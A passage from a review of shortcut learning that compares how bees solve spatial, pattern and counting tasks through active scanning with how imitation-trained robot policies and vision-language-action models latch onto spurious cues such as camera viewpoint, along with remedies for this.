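The grid-world agents relied on correlations that their own routines had produced. An agent can also make a task easier by choosing which part of a scene to look at, without changing the correlations in its world. Some of the best evidence comes from bees, because researchers have filmed their flight paths during tests of abstract concepts and counting.

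### The above/below task

Avarguès-Weber, Dyer and Giurfa (2010), in *Conceptualization of above and below relationships by an insect*, tested whether honeybees can learn a spatial relation regardless of which objects stand in it. The bees flew into a Y-shaped maze with a printed pattern at the end of each arm. Every pattern contained two shapes, one above the other. One shape, the referent, stayed the same throughout (for example, a black cross), while the other, the target, changed from trial to trial. In one arm the target was above the referent, and in the other the same target was below it. Some bees found sugar solution at the "above" pattern and bitter quinine at the "below" pattern, and for others the two were swapped.

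After fifty training trials, the bees took a transfer test with a target shape they had never seen and no sugar in either arm. They still favoured the arrangement they had learned to prefer. A bee that had only memorised the training pictures would have had little reason to prefer one new picture over another. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues proposed that the bees judged the position of one shape relative to the other.

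Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, accept that bees can solve the task but describe an easier way to do it. Every pattern contains a cross and one other shape, the target, so the target is above the cross if the lower shape is the cross, and below it otherwise. A bee trained on "above" can therefore fly to the lower shape, go to the feeder if it finds a cross, and leave if it doesn't. It doesn't have to look at the upper shape or learn anything about the targets.

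The transfer test cannot rule this out because it changed the target but kept the cross. The rule "look for a cross at the bottom" therefore picks the same arm as the concept does, on new patterns as well as old ones. An experimenter could tell the two apart by teaching the bees a new referent on its own and then putting it in place of the cross. A bee that had learned the relation could apply it to the new referent, but a bee that looked for a cross would not find one. The experimenter could also show a lone cross in the lower half of the sheet. A bee using the simple rule would accept it, although a single shape is not above or below anything.

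### Nineteen bees on high-speed video

Guiraud and colleagues repeated the original experiment over three summers but did not run those tests. Two cameras above the maze each recorded 120 frames per second. Each bee first had 15 trials in which a cross came with sugar and a blank sheet with quinine, then 50 trials with pairs of shapes. The experimenters used four of five target shapes in training and kept the fifth for the transfer test.

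In the analysis, 4 of the 9 bees trained on "above" and 7 of the 10 trained on "below" learned the task. Every bee in the original experiment had succeeded. Guiraud and colleagues suggest that the colonies, the weather or small changes in procedure may explain the difference.

A bee counted as a learner if it chose correctly in at least 60% of its last 20 trials and in at least 70% of one of the last two blocks of ten. By a simple binomial calculation, a bee that guessed would meet this standard about 21% of the time, so 19 guessing bees would produce about four learners. The eleven learners are far too many to explain by luck alone, but perhaps two of them were guessing.

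| | 11 learners | 8 non-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the last 10 training trials | 66.4% | 48.8% |
| Correct first choices in the transfer test | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| Correct share of all touches in the transfer test | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| Wrong arms that bees left for the other arm | 48 of 252 (19%) | 14 of 228 (6%) |

The transfer result is modest. Each bee took the test twice, so 63.6% corresponds to 14 correct first choices out of 22. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in seven. The count of all touches during the 45-second tests is stronger evidence that the learners could handle the new shape.

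On entering an arm, the bees inspected the lower shape first in 64.2% of cases, flew straight to the feeder in 22.2%, and inspected the upper shape first in 13.7%. Their second stop was usually a feeder, whereas a bee comparing the two shapes up close would go to the other shape next. This behavior fits the simple rule much better than it fits a comparison.

Thirteen of the 19 bees also had a strong habit of entering the same arm first, each favoring either the left or the right, whatever the patterns showed. As a group, the learners did not enter the correct arm significantly more often than chance, though the result was close to significant (p = 0.077).

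Inspecting the patterns up close added roughly six percentage points to the learners' accuracy over the whole of training, though a bee that applied the rule every time would have scored 100%. The 11 learners made 550 training flights and entered the wrong arm first on 252 of them, so their first arm was correct about 54% of the time. They left the wrong arm 48 times and abandoned about 5% of the correct ones, which gives about 60% correct choices, close to the 61% that Guiraud and colleagues report.

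Looking at the lower shape was also not enough to learn the task. Unsuccessful bees inspected it first about as often as learners did, and Guiraud and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in where they looked. The unsuccessful bees had collected the evidence they needed but failed to use it, and learners were three times as likely to leave a wrong arm.

One bee, B8, may have learned more than the rule. In its last ten training trials it picked the correct arm nine times from the central chamber, before it got close to either pattern. It had also done better than average earlier on. Guiraud and colleagues treat it as a possible concept learner, and that caution seems right. A guessing bee gets nine or more out of ten about 1% of the time, and among 19 guessing bees the chance that at least one does so is nearly 20%. Choosing correctly from a distance also wouldn't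 show that B8 had learned the concept, because a bee that can see the patterns from the chamber can look at only the lower shape from there.

### Feeders that bees could taste in flight

In a pilot study, Guiraud and colleagues filmed two bees and found a second cue. The bees briefly touched the feeders with their antennae as they flew past, which let them check for sugar before deciding whether to land. These touches are too short to see with the naked eye or on ordinary video. Hans's observers missed the questioner's tiny head movements in much the same way, but here the bees made the informative contact themselves.

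A bee with this habit could do well in training without looking at the patterns. Guiraud and colleagues therefore replaced the protruding feeders with small tubes that a bee had to enter, or at least put its head into. They also used fresh sheets for every trial and washed the tubes, because bees leave scents that could guide them on later visits. In the original study, the sheets were fresh only in the tests.

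Taste and scent cannot explain the original transfer result, because the test feeders held no sugar and the sheets were new, but either could have raised the original training scores. An experimenter can remove a cue only after noticing that the agent has access to it, which is a practical reason to film an agent that controls its own sensors.

### Where bumblebees look on a plus sign

The rule for the above/below task would be a shortcut, as defined here, if it failed when an incidental feature of the test changed. MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a different problem in *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*. They trained 40 bumblebees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. Half of the bees found sugar at the plus sign and half at the multiplication sign. Honeybees had failed on these patterns in earlier experiments where they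 had to decide from a distance.

The bumblebees could fly as close to the patterns as they liked, and their accuracy was above 90% after 70 choices. They did not choose from a distance, since only 15 of the 25 bees in the filmed test inspected the correct pattern first, which is no better than chance. They hovered 1 to 5 centimetres from a pattern for about a second and a half before landing or leaving. They went to the lower part of the pattern first in nearly nine out of ten inspections.

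The experimenters then showed the bees only half of each pattern. With the bottom halves, the bees still preferred the correct one. With the top halves, they had no preference, even though the top half of a plus sign differs from the top half of a multiplication sign just as much as the bottom halves do. Many of them went on hovering over the blank space where the lower half should have been. (The paper's discussion mistakenly says that there was no bottom-half test, but its design and results both include one.)

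In a further test with single bars, bees trained on the plus preferred the vertical bar, while bees trained on the multiplication sign liked both diagonals equally. The first group therefore probably used a rule like "land if there is an upright bar at the bottom", which gives the right answer on every complete pattern but no answer when only the top half is shown.

The training method and the view also affect how much of a pattern bees learn. MaBouDi and colleagues describe earlier work in which honeybees learned only the lower half of a pattern when the alternative was a blank sheet, but both halves when the alternative was another pattern. Those honeybees chose from a distance, where they could see the whole sheet. The bumblebees also had to reject another pattern but could approach it, and they learned the lower part. These results are consistent with free movement narrowing what the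 bees learned, but do not prove it, because the experiments differ in species and apparatus.

Chickens similarly depend on a fixed approach. Each bird develops its own path when it learns to tell patterns apart, and it fails when something disrupts that path.

### One simulated brain, several ways of looking

Experimenters cannot easily make a bee look elsewhere, so it is hard to tell from its behaviour how much its scanning path contributes. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision shows how spatiotemporal encoding in lobula*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) built a simulated bee brain in which they could change the path while keeping the network the same.

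The simulated eye moves sideways across a pattern and takes five overlapping snapshots. Simulated neurons combine the snapshots with different delays, so a neuron may respond most strongly to an upright bar crossing the view from left to right. The network learns these responses from photographs of flowers and natural scenes, without rewards. A later stage learns which responses are associated with sugar. The table shows how well 20 simulated bees told the plus from the multiplication sign.

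| How the simulated bee looked | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, normal speed (0.1 m/s) | at least 98% |
| Lower half, normal speed | at least 96% |
| Fast scan (0.3 m/s) | 70% |
| Whole pattern, normal speed | 60–63% |
| No movement | 60% |

The model scored much worse when it scanned the whole pattern than when it scanned only the lower half, possibly because the two signs then produced more similar neural activity. When the model scanned only the lower half, its neurons responded to the plus and the multiplication sign in clearly different ways. When it scanned everything, the responses overlapped more, so the learning stage had less information for distinguishing the signs. From more than 10 centimetres away, the model could not tell the signs apart.

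The researchers, not the model, chose these paths, partly by copying the flights of real bees, so the results show how much a good path helps but not how a bee finds one. With the lower-half scan, the model also failed on patterns that real bees can learn, in which each of four quadrants contains stripes at a particular angle. A bee that solves them must either scan differently or combine its views in a way that the model cannot.

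### Counting one item at a time

In an experiment first done in the 1990s, bees learned to find food after passing a certain number of landmarks. According to *Counting insects*, most bees went by the distance they had flown, but a clear minority searched after the usual number of landmarks. In a later laboratory experiment that varied the cues separately, bees kept track of up to about four landmarks.

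Bees also seem to count the items in a picture one at a time. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns to Solve Numerosity Tasks* reports that bumblebees learned to tell two items from four, or one from three, and then succeeded with new numbers, shapes and colours. People see at a glance whether a picture contains two dots or three, but the bees flew from item to item, took longer over larger numbers, and rarely (less than 1% of the time) returned to an item they had already inspected.

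Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* *to Estimate Numerosity*, asked how little machinery an animal needs once it scans in this way. From 1 to 2 centimetres away, the simulated bee sees only a small patch of the display at a time, like a spotlight moving across it. Its network works as follows:

- The first neuron responds whenever the brightness of the patch changes, as it does when the bee flies onto a dark item or off it.
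- The second receives a strong signal from the first and keeps it for a while, so it is close to its maximum after any recent change.
- The third receives a weak signal and also keeps it, so its activity grows with the number of changes so far.
- The fourth subtracts the third neuron's activity from the second's. Its output falls as the bee passes more items.

A bee that wants two items rather than four can leave if this output drops below a threshold during the scan, and land otherwise. Given a real bee's recorded flight path, the model predicted which displays the bee would accept and reject.

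Vasas and Chittka then applied the model to a task by Scarlett Howard and colleagues (2018), who had concluded that honeybees understand "less than", "greater than" and even zero. The model also ranked an empty display below one with a single item, and like animals, it made more mistakes when two numbers were close together. It outperformed the real bees, which had failed to choose zero over two. But Howard's team had not recorded any flight paths, so Vasas and Chittka had to assume an ideal path that passed over each item exactly once. The network's settings also matter, and *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* notes that Vasas and Chittka had tuned them by hand.

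The model therefore shows that four simulated neurons can be enough if the flight path makes the task much easier, but not that bees use such a circuit. The model also adds up changes in brightness rather than counting items, so it should register a single striped shape as several plain ones. Showing real bees one display with a striped shape and another with three plain ones would test whether they make the same mistake.

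### When number and appearance disagree

Patterns with more items usually also have more of some other visual property. Several small squares have more total edge than one large square with the same area, and they make the picture busier. The usual measure of busyness is spatial frequency, the amount of alternation between light and dark. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) calculated these properties for the patterns in Howard's zero experiment. The total black area was the same in every pattern, but edge length and spatial frequency both rose closely with the number of items (correlations above 0.9). The convex hull, which is the area enclosed by a line stretched around all the items, also tended to rise.

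They trained 20 honeybees on these patterns, half to choose more items and half to choose fewer. Each bee continued until it had made eight correct choices out of ten, which took 41 choices on average. Three tests without rewards followed:

| Test | What differed between the displays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New shapes | Number and the other cues, in agreement | 71.3% chose the trained number rule |
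| Equal numbers | Only the other cues (two items in every display) | 67.5% followed the cues |
| Conflict | Three items against two, with the other cues reversed | 63.3% followed the cues |

The conflict test is a crossed-cue test, in which the cue points to one response and the real task to another. A bee that had learned "choose more" should have picked three items over two, but the bees chose the two items, which had more edge and looked busier, about 63% of the time. This figure is their shortcut rate, the share of crossed-cue trials in which an agent follows the cue.

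MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine simulated neurons that respond to spatial frequency and learn from reward. It reproduced the main results of the zero experiment without any representation of number. An empty display has no alternating light and dark areas, so the network ranks it below every other display. This makes the finding that bees treat zero as the smallest number much less surprising.

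None of the tests varied the number of items while holding all other cues equal. They show that bees follow appearance when it conflicts with number, but the bees may also have learned something about number and given it less weight. MaBouDi and colleagues explicitly do not rule out that some animals have a sense of number. In an earlier experiment, they showed bumblebees ten displays at once and found no sign that the bees relied on edge length. They acknowledge that those bees could still have judged the time needed to scan a display, or added up visual changes during the scan.

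### Replies from those who defend counting

According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, Howard's team had already answered other criticism by saying that it had shown bees thousands of different patterns and had controlled for convex hull, density, arrangement and total area. That list does not include edge length or spatial frequency, the two properties that tracked number most closely in the 2021 analysis.

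In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the researchers behind the zero experiment, respond to the point about spatial frequency. Bees have much blurrier vision than people, so a calculation from the printed image includes fine detail that a bee cannot see. The team recalculated the patterns' properties using only the spatial frequencies that honeybees can perceive. The link between the number of items and the busyness of the picture then became much less consistent, according to ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count new study suggests*. Zanon and colleagues conclude that honeybees process number itself.

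This is a good objection to the nine-neuron model, which depends on spatial frequency, but it has less force against the bees' behaviour in the 2021 tests. Those bees preferred one of two displays that contained the same number of items, so something other than number must have guided them, whichever property it was. The evidence supports the researchers' statement in Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026) that some of the proposed low-level explanations "are not sufficient" to account for the behaviour, but not the stronger claim in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* that the earlier criticisms do not hold up.

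A different design avoids the choice between two unequal displays. In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, bees learned one number and then saw two identical displays of another number, one on the left and one on the right. Whether they preferred the left or the right display depended on the number they had learned, not on any difference between the displays. But the bee still has to compare the new display with the one it remembers, and it might do so by edge length or another property unless separate controls prevent it.

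Researchers similarly disagree about whether bees learn the concepts "same" and "different". In *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, Giurfa (2021) reviews the experiments and argues that no low-level strategy can explain them. Vasas and Chittka point to a simulated circuit that matches the bees' performance without anything they would call a concept, though this shows only that a simpler explanation is possible.

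### Regularities that are visible and relations that are not

In *Trading Spaces* (1997), Andy Clark and Chris Thornton gave a general account of why some learning problems are much harder than others. In the easier problems, particular input values go with particular outputs, so the pattern is visible in the input. In the harder ones, the output depends on a relation between inputs, and the learner sees no pattern until it recodes the inputs in terms of that relation.

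Two lamps make a simple example. Suppose each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other, and a reward comes when exactly one is on. Then:

P(reward) = P(reward | first lamp on) = P(reward | second lamp on) = 1/2

Neither lamp alone helps predict the reward. If the learner recodes the pair as r, with r = 1 when the lamps differ and r = 0 when they match, then P(reward | r = 1) = 1 and the problem is trivial. The hard part is finding r. Clark and Thornton argued that there are too many possible recodings for a learner to search without guidance, so successful learners must reuse recodings that they or others have already found.

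In one example, a simulated robot had to approach small objects and avoid large ones. An object 10 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away fills about 11 degrees of the view, and so does an object 20 centimetres wide and one metre away. The robot therefore cannot judge size from apparent width alone and has to relate width to distance.

The robot can also solve the problem by moving. If it always drives to within 50 centimetres of an object before judging it, the small object fills 11 degrees and the large one about 23. Apparent width is then a reliable guide, so movement replaces the recoding and the robot no longer needs to work out the relation.

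The honeybees' behaviour in the maze can be understood in the same way. Guiraud and colleagues printed each pair of shapes at a random position on the sheet, so no fixed spot reliably contained the answer. But a bee that flew to the lower shape had the informative part of the pattern in front of its eyes on every visit, and whether that shape was a cross always predicted whether there was sugar.

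### Falling circles and diamonds

Randall Beer studied this kind of solution in a simulated agent simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), an object falls from the top of a two-dimensional world while the agent slides left or right below it. The agent senses distance along seven rays and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

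Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to find a strategy instead of programming one. The algorithm repeatedly varied the settings of a small neural network and kept the versions that performed best. The agent Beer analysed began by moving under the object, then scanned it from side to side as it fell, and finally either stayed underneath or moved away.

A simplified calculation, with sizes chosen for illustration, shows what the sideways movement can add. Take a circle and a diamond that are both 30 units wide, and an agent with a single ray that points straight up. When the agent is exactly below the centre, a circle and a diamond at the same height give the same reading. If the agent then moves sideways by x, the distance to the object's lower edge grows by

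circle: 15 − √(15² − x²)

diamond: x

For a movement of 3 units, the reading grows by about 0.3 for the circle and by 3 for the diamond. The object also falls a little during the movement, but that affects both shapes equally. The first reading contained no information about shape, but after a short movement the growth in the reading differs between the two shapes by a factor of ten. Beer's agent had seven rays, so it received more information at any one moment, but its readings still mixed shape with height and sideways position.

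The calculation also shows how this strategy could fail. A square falling with a flat side down has a level lower edge, so moving slightly sideways does not change the reading. An agent that catches whatever produces little change would catch the square. It can tell apart the two objects it evolved with, but it does not recognise circles in general. This is a prediction about the simplified agent, not one of Beer's results.

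### Shortcuts and embodied solutions

Researchers disagree about whether such a solution is a lesser achievement. Beer thought it a mistake to look for the category inside the agent's network, because the sorting depends on the network, the body and the falling object together. On this view, movement is part of how the agent perceives, and a test that prevents it measures something else. In support of this view, honeybees could not tell a plus from a multiplication sign at a distance, but bumblebees that were free to approach the same patterns learned the difference easily.

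Vasas and Chittka similarly see little value in ranking tasks by how hard they would be for an animal that thinks in human-like symbols. They would rather study the routines that animals use and the computation these require. They call active scanning a shortcut in the sense of an efficient method, not necessarily one that fails when the test changes. Scanning from the bottom may also suit a bee's everyday foraging. MaBouDi and colleagues mention in their study of the plus sign that the lower flowers on a stem are usually older and larger and contain more nectar.

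The opposing argument starts from the question Avarguès-Weber and colleagues set out to answer, which was whether bees can form a concept of "above". A concept should apply to any pair of objects, but the lower-shape rule applies only to pairs that include the familiar cross. The rule may be clever and well suited to the maze, but using it is not evidence that a bee has the concept.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Flying up to the lower shape is a legitimate part of bees' ability to learn to sort these patterns, but it also lets them succeed without understanding a spatial relation. Similarly, Beer's agent is evidence that a small network with a moving body can sort circles from diamonds, but a claim about shape in general would need tests with other shapes.

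The way an agent looks is separate from the rule it applies to what it sees. One-by-one scanning is compatible with real counting, since people also point at objects in turn when there are many, but it is equally compatible with adding up edges. The bumblebees' scanning carried over to new numbers, shapes and colours, so it does not look like a shortcut. The honeybees' preference for more edge and busier pictures does look like one, because it led them to the wrong display in the conflict test.

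For the plus sign, it is harder to separate where the bumblebees looked from what they preferred. Their rule failed on the top halves largely because they kept looking in the wrong place. A bee that had learned to search for a bar wherever one appeared might have passed with the same preference for upright bars. Training bees with top and bottom halves in random order would show whether they can learn such a search or will keep looking at the lower edge.

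Vasas and Chittka list several tests that could show what rule bees follow when they scan displays in number tasks. If bees accumulate a signal that fades with time, a delay halfway through a scan should make them underestimate the number of items. Forcing them to view the display from farther away should make them less accurate. Their model compares each display separately with a threshold, which is enough to find the largest or smallest number but not the middle of three. A bee that learned to choose the middle number, with edge length and other visual cues controlled, would be using more than this circuit.

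## Robots trained on demonstrations that other people recorded

Many robots learn by imitating recordings of a person or program carrying out the task. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action from the recorded observations. The demonstrator's habits and the position of the cameras can create false correlations in this data, but the network's own actions cannot, because it does not act while it trains.

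### Who chooses the views

The training data follow P^expert, the distribution of the demonstrator's trajectories. At test time, the robot's own policy π chooses the actions, so the trajectories follow P^π. Testing on held-out recordings can't detect this mismatch, because they also come from P^expert.

How much control the robot has over its view depends on the camera. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for shortcuts using camera viewpoints that the researchers chose. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) did the same in one simulated test and used backgrounds and object colours as cues in its other tests. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for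 Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a real robot had one view from above and one from its wrist, so moving the arm changed the wrist view. Only Shang and Ryoo let the robot aim a camera separately from its arm.

### The brake light and the copycat

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example of an imitation shortcut. In this thought experiment, two identical networks learn to drive a car from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, so "brake if the light is on" predicts most of their actions.

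On the road, the first network's own braking controls the light. If the light is off, the network doesn't brake, so the light stays off even when a pedestrian steps out. The second network drives better with less information because it had to learn to respond to the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though "causal confusion" is more common. Switching the light on or off from outside, which the do-operator represents, would not change what the expert driver does.

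They tested the idea by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

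De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove about half as far (145 against 269). It also needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the collision counts varied widely.

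Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the problem to one common cue, the expert's previous action. Suppose a 300-frame recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and pulling away when it turns green. A "copycat" policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one frame, so it scores 99.7%, but in a real car it would never leave the light. Wen and colleagues proposed that copycats arise when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can infer past actions from recent observations.

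To look for copycats, they trained a separate network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. With all six simulated bodies they tested, the imitators were more predictable than the experts. On Humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. Some imitators controlling Half-Cheetah, a running robot, never started to move. The more an imitator's predictability exceeded the expert's, the worse it tended to perform.

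Both papers also proposed remedies. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by testing policies in the environment or asking the expert about selected situations. Wen and colleagues used only the recordings. They trained the imitator against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal features. The adversary also received the correct next action, so training did not push the imitator to discard information that the two actions shared.

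Chuang, Yang and colleagues later extended these ideas to larger inputs. Their architecture in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) handles camera images, and they reported better results than earlier remedies in a driving simulator. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes copying as a significant challenge and lists other remedies, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls copying the "latching problem" and treats the hazard that made the expert brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

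### A visual cue that replaces the instruction

Many newer robots also receive an instruction in words, such as "put the cup on the left". A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. If the training images show which task comes next, the policy can succeed without using the instruction.

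Gerigk and colleagues define this formally. Let T be the task that the instruction names, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z an irrelevant visual cue, and A the action. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), while a shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z). The shortcut becomes available when the training data satisfy

I(T; Z) > 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

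A simple case shows how this works. Suppose there are two equally common tasks and two cues, and the cue points to the wrong task in a fraction q of the demonstrations for each task. Then, in bits,

I(T; Z) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If q is 0, the cue identifies the task as reliably as the instruction does, and both policies fit the demonstrations equally well. If q is 0.1, the cue carries about 0.53 bits of information about the task. It still identifies the right task 90% of the time, but the network can reduce its training error on the remaining 10% by using the instruction. If q is 0.5, the cue carries no information about the task.

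A positive value makes the shortcut possible, but a network may not learn it. Gerigk and colleagues trained eight VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, with a different camera angle for each task, and then swapped the angles. A model using the shortcut would attempt the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, a small model, never did this, while MiniVLA and π0.5 did it in 100% of runs, after rounding. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language network with another was enough to produce shortcuts. Neither the size of that network nor its general benchmark scores predicted the result.

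SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, but it succeeded in only 10% of the swapped runs and failed in the rest without taking the shortcut. It sometimes took shortcuts on a real robot. When both the colour of a cup and the background matched the task in training, it followed those cues in 27.5% of the swapped trials.

### How separate datasets produce shortcuts

Large robot datasets can contain such correlations by accident. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. They found little visual variety within each of the 27 sub-datasets they examined and little overlap between them. A laboratory usually films its own few tasks in its own rooms, so the background or camera angle can help predict the task.

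Three policies trained on the collection showed the effect. In a simulated scene, they were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried instead to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

Their mathematical model has two equally large sub-datasets. Let u stand for the factors that matter to the task and v for those that don't. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. If the two sub-datasets share no values of u or v, then v reveals which sub-dataset an example came from, which gives exactly one bit of information about u. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy, or variety, of u and v:

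2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. The formula follows because H(u) is one bit, for the choice of sub-dataset, plus the average entropy of u within each sub-dataset. The same holds for v.

If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, the highest possible value. With four equally likely tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result falls to one third. The viewpoint still gives one bit of information about the task, but it now only narrows the choice to four tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

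Overlap between sub-datasets also helps. In the model, overlap ranges from 0 (no shared values) to 4 (complete overlap). With C = 8, the normalised information is at most 0.2 when the overlap is 2, and it is 0 when the overlap is complete.

Experiments in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, broadly supported the model. Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on two sub-datasets with different viewpoints and object positions, then tested them with the pairings of viewpoint and position swapped. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller gaps between them reduced shortcuts. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they learned to do the right task. More object positions did not help a policy that received no language instructions, perhaps because it had no other way to tell which task to do.

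More variety can also make generalization worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on new pairings fell to zero. The ten viewpoints split the data into ten separate groups, so each viewpoint again identified one task.

On a real robot, they fine-tuned the VLA π0 on two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and had a shortcut score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and they saw no more shortcuts. When they instead used software to generate the missing views, success rose to 55% and the shortcut score fell to 0.15.

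### Swapping tasks and viewpoints

Kim and colleagues used a larger version of this test to compare training methods. They divided ten LIBERO tasks into two groups. In training, the cameras filmed the first group from angles between 10° and 25° and the second from angles between 55° and 70°. In the main test, they swapped the angles, placing the camera at 70° for the first group and 10° for the second. A run counted towards the shortcut rate if the robot carried out a task from the group paired with that angle in training. A separate test used an angle midway between the two ranges.

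Their own method, DILL, first trains two encoders on altered copies of robot videos. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip when the viewpoint, lighting or background changes. The domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips with the same alteration. A further training term discourages overlap between the two encoders' features. The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few moments, while a penalty keeps its representation of the present separate from the domain encoder's features.

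| Training method | Success, training pairings | Success, midway angle | Success, swapped angles | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Imitation with altered extra data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Also predicts ordinary future features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| Predicts view-invariant future features | 60% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| View-invariant features, no prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
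| Full DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The extra data gave the best score on the training pairings but barely changed the shortcut rate. Predicting ordinary future features also had little effect, probably because those features still contained information about the viewpoint. With the same architecture and extra data, changing the prediction target to view-invariant features reduced the shortcut rate from 65% to 6%.

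The version without prediction did slightly better than full DILL on the swapped tests, so prediction was not what removed the shortcut, although that version did worse on the training pairings. With full DILL, the robot did neither the right task nor the shortcut task in 37% of the swapped runs, so avoiding the shortcut was not enough to make it do the right task.

In a test on a real robot arm, Kim and colleagues always paired instructions about a red target with the left camera and instructions about a blue target with the right camera, then swapped the cameras. Imitation alone succeeded in 29.7% of trials and followed the shortcut in 47.2%. DILL succeeded in 80.2% and was not observed following the shortcut. A version of DILL that used features of the present instead of the future did about as well, at 83.3%.

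### Removing, masking or ignoring the cue

Covering the dashboard is the simplest remedy, but the designer has to know where the cue is. Newer methods try to change what the network learns from the full image, and they differ in what someone has to specify in advance.

Gerigk and colleagues propose "task scrubbing", which aims to make visual cues less useful during training. A small classifier learns to identify the task from the network's visual features, and the network is trained to produce features that make the classifier fail. The method needs a label for each task but not for the cue. Classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features, so the method does not erase the cue. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the features keep changing during training, so the words become the more reliable guide.

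Scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate in the LIBERO swap test from 99% to 0% and raised its success from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the training pairings. For π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs, but the shortcut rate in the third was still about 90%. π0.5's average success on the training pairings also fell from 66% to 45%. In another simulator, where the background colour was the cue, scrubbing eliminated π0's shortcuts but lowered its success on the training pairings from 94% to 85%.

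The strength of the scrubbing has to be tuned for each model, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by how well the policy did on the swapped tests. An engineer who doesn't know the cue cannot build those tests. Choosing the strength reliably from ordinary training conditions remains an open problem.

Sun and colleagues use masks to steer the policy's attention. People mark the robot and the relevant objects in videos, and a small network learns to produce such masks from an image and an instruction. During fine-tuning, the policy receives a penalty when its attention differs from the mask. The policy always sees the full image, and it does not need the mask network at test time.

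Sun and colleagues tested this by placing three to five irrelevant objects on the table. Across eight simulated tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose from 41% to 71% with these distractors and from 83% to 88% without them. On five real tasks, the success rate under changed conditions rose from 27% to 53%. But a policy can fail among unfamiliar objects without following a shortcut, and they did not measure how often the robot did a task that matched a cue instead of the task it was given.

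Guiding attention may also not be enough to solve the viewpoint problem. A mask can direct a policy away from a towel in the background, but the camera angle changes how the relevant objects look too. Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to images directly. This greatly increased the influence of language in every model they tested, but the shortcut rate was still 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5. Their penalty applied to the whole image, so it was not a test of Sun and colleagues' masks.

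| Remedy | Test | Success, before and after | Shortcut rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing, π0 | Swapped viewpoints, simulation | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| Scrubbing, π0.5 | Swapped viewpoints, simulation | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| Masks, π0.5 | Distractors, simulation | 41% → 71% | Not measured |
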